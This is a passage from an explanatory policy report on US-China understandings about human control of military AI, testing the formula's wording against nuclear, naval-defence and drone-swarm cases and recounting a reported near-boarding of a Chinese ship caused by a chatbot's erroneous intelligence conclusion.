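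A nuclear attack is a major military action by any definition. A president's order to launch would satisfy all three sentences, as well as the Lima statement, even if it rested on a false AI warning. The only possible exception is the first sentence, because an AI system that classifies a dot on a radar screen as a missile has arguably made a military decision. If so, an officer might have to check the classification before anyone acts on it. Bessent probably did not mean this, but such a check would be the most valuable thing the formula could add to the Lima statement.

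**A ship's automatic missile defence.** Suppose a warship first detects a missile skimming the waves 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile will arrive in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in 28. Several may come at once. Both navies therefore have guns that can find, track and fire at missiles automatically, such as the American Phalanx and the Chinese Type 1130. The captain switches on the automatic mode and can switch it off.

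Bessent's first sentence would forbid this if it required a person to be involved in each decision to fire. Neither navy would accept that, so either the sentence isn't meant literally or switching on the gun counts as involvement. The second and third sentences don't apply, because shooting down a missile is hardly a major operation. But if the gun mistook a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea for a missile and killed the pilot, the consequences could be very serious. Officials would then be arguing about whether an action becomes major because of its size or its consequences.

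Suppose an officer sends 200 attack drones to a stretch of coast with instructions to destroy military vehicles for the next six hours. The drones share what they see and divide the targets among themselves. If one operator had to approve every strike and spent 30 seconds on each, the last drone would wait 100 minutes, and its target might have left by then. The officer will be tempted to approve the mission once and let the drones carry out the strikes without further approval.

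The third sentence would allow this, because a person launched the operation. Under the second, it depends on whether the attack is major, and the first would forbid it unless the launch order counts as involvement in every later decision. The American directive would normally require senior officials to review the drones beforehand. China's UN paper would allow them as long as someone could call them back. If the enemy jammed their radio link, nobody could call them back, but the drones would still lack some of the other characteristics on China's list.

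| Case | Human in "any military decisions" | Not "autonomous for major military actions" | Human involved in the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| President orders a nuclear launch after a false AI warning | Allowed, unless the warning itself counts as a decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ship's gun fires automatically at a missile | Forbidden, unless switching it on is enough | Allowed, as too small | Allowed |
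| Swarm picks its own targets for six hours | Forbidden, unless the launch order is enough | Depends on "major" | Allowed |

A government could easily avoid the rule by splitting one large attack among ten officers with 20 drones each and calling none of the ten attacks major. Counting weapons is also a poor way to judge whether an attack is major. One drone that destroys an early-warning radar on the other country's territory is more dangerous than 200 that destroy trucks, because that country may think a nuclear attack is next. A list of targets that always require a person's decision would be harder to evade than a rule that depends on the word "major".

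"Involved" is even vaguer, since it could describe either a commander who has studied the target and can cancel the strike or a technician who presses a button when a light turns green.

### The Chinese cargo ship

The American military's near-boarding of a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 is a good test of how much human involvement helps, because people took part in every step. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. When asked about it, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they were not aware of the situation, according to Huxiu. Later accounts repeat CNN's without independently confirming it, so the details are only as reliable as its four sources.

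Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives one of the fuller versions:

1. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst did not notice the mistake, and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
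4. Commanders treated the report like any other. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it and called the operation off.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One of its sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China might have answered a boarding in the Middle East with only a furious protest. But an armed boarding can go wrong, and the crew might have resisted.

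Having a human in the decision stopped the operation, though only just, but did not stop the false report from reaching commanders. The analyst was best placed to catch the error and missed it. The second use of AI then made the error harder to find by making the chatbot's guess look like a checked fact. The commanders who ordered the preparations used their own judgment, but they did not know where their information came from.

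If the boarding had gone ahead, it would have complied with all three of Bessent's sentences, because the AI system launched nothing and chose no target by itself. A rule about who gives the final order would have been less useful here than one requiring analysts to mark AI-generated conclusions and somebody else to check them against the original intelligence. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them when it selects targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

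Target checks can fail without AI too, and few people do this work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a case in which the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who took part in the private talks with China, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that in 2017 he could already barely find people for the work. If that is still true, the armed forces may not have enough people who can tell when the machine is wrong, even if a human takes part in every decision.

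The Huxiu commentary suggests that the ship was the reason for the incident channel, because CNN published its story two days before the New York talks. The timing is weak evidence, because an American official had already proposed a channel on AI in May. Officials who knew about the ship in May could have had it in mind, but none has said so, and the September texts do not mention it.

### Speed and secrecy

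Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. He is probably right about nuclear launches, because neither president wants a machine to make that decision. But competition is a major reason for adopting AI in most other military uses. The Pentagon wants to make decisions faster partly because it fears falling behind China, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Human deliberation slows those decisions, but one of CNN's sources said that AI also lets people reach bad ideas faster.

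In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. The strategy aims to give roughly three million soldiers and civilian staff access to AI tools. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

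Neither the strategy nor the command breaks the Shenzhen understanding. A single command might make it easier to apply one standard of human judgment to all American drones. But both create pressure to approve more weapons more quickly, and an official told to remove barriers may want to shorten the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires.

China's programmes are harder to judge because China publishes less about them. The obstacles to checking the Lima statement apply to drones too. After a strike, investigators can learn from the wreckage which sensors and chips the drone carried, but not whether an officer approved the target. The record of that would be on the attacker's computers, and it may be false or missing.

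The two governments could still explain their rules to each other. The United States could describe how its officials review an autonomous weapon, and China could say whether it has a similar procedure, which would be new information. Both could state in advance which defensive systems on their ships fire automatically, so that the other side's pilots know what to stay away from. Each has a reason to be truthful about these systems, because a warning that keeps a Chinese aircraft away from an American ship protects both crews.

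### The military contacts that do meet

US and Chinese officers meet regularly and could discuss military AI at those meetings. The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Its members discussed how to strengthen communication and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesperson quoted by Global Times. The maritime safety talks in Shanghai ran from 18 to 20 November, at the same time as the Shenzhen summit. In September, General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, at a conference in Canada.

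These contacts are better than they were after the balloon incident in 2023. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that Washington was seeking "strategic stability" and not the "strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Beijing also uses "strategic stability" to describe the relationship it wants.

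In September the two armed forces promised to quickly finish a memorandum on crisis communication. The Korea Times, citing the South China Morning Post, describes it as a memorandum on accident prevention and reports that work has been slow because officials within the US administration disagree about it. The delay this time therefore seems to come at least partly from Washington.

None of the published accounts of these meetings mentions AI. The economic officials who run the AI dialogue have no authority over weapons, and the officers who meet about accidents do not seem to have taken up what their presidents discussed in Shenzhen. The crisis communication group would be a sensible place to start, because its members already discuss how one side might misread the other. They could discuss, for example, what a captain should do when a vessel from the other navy comes too close and has no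 crew to answer the radio.
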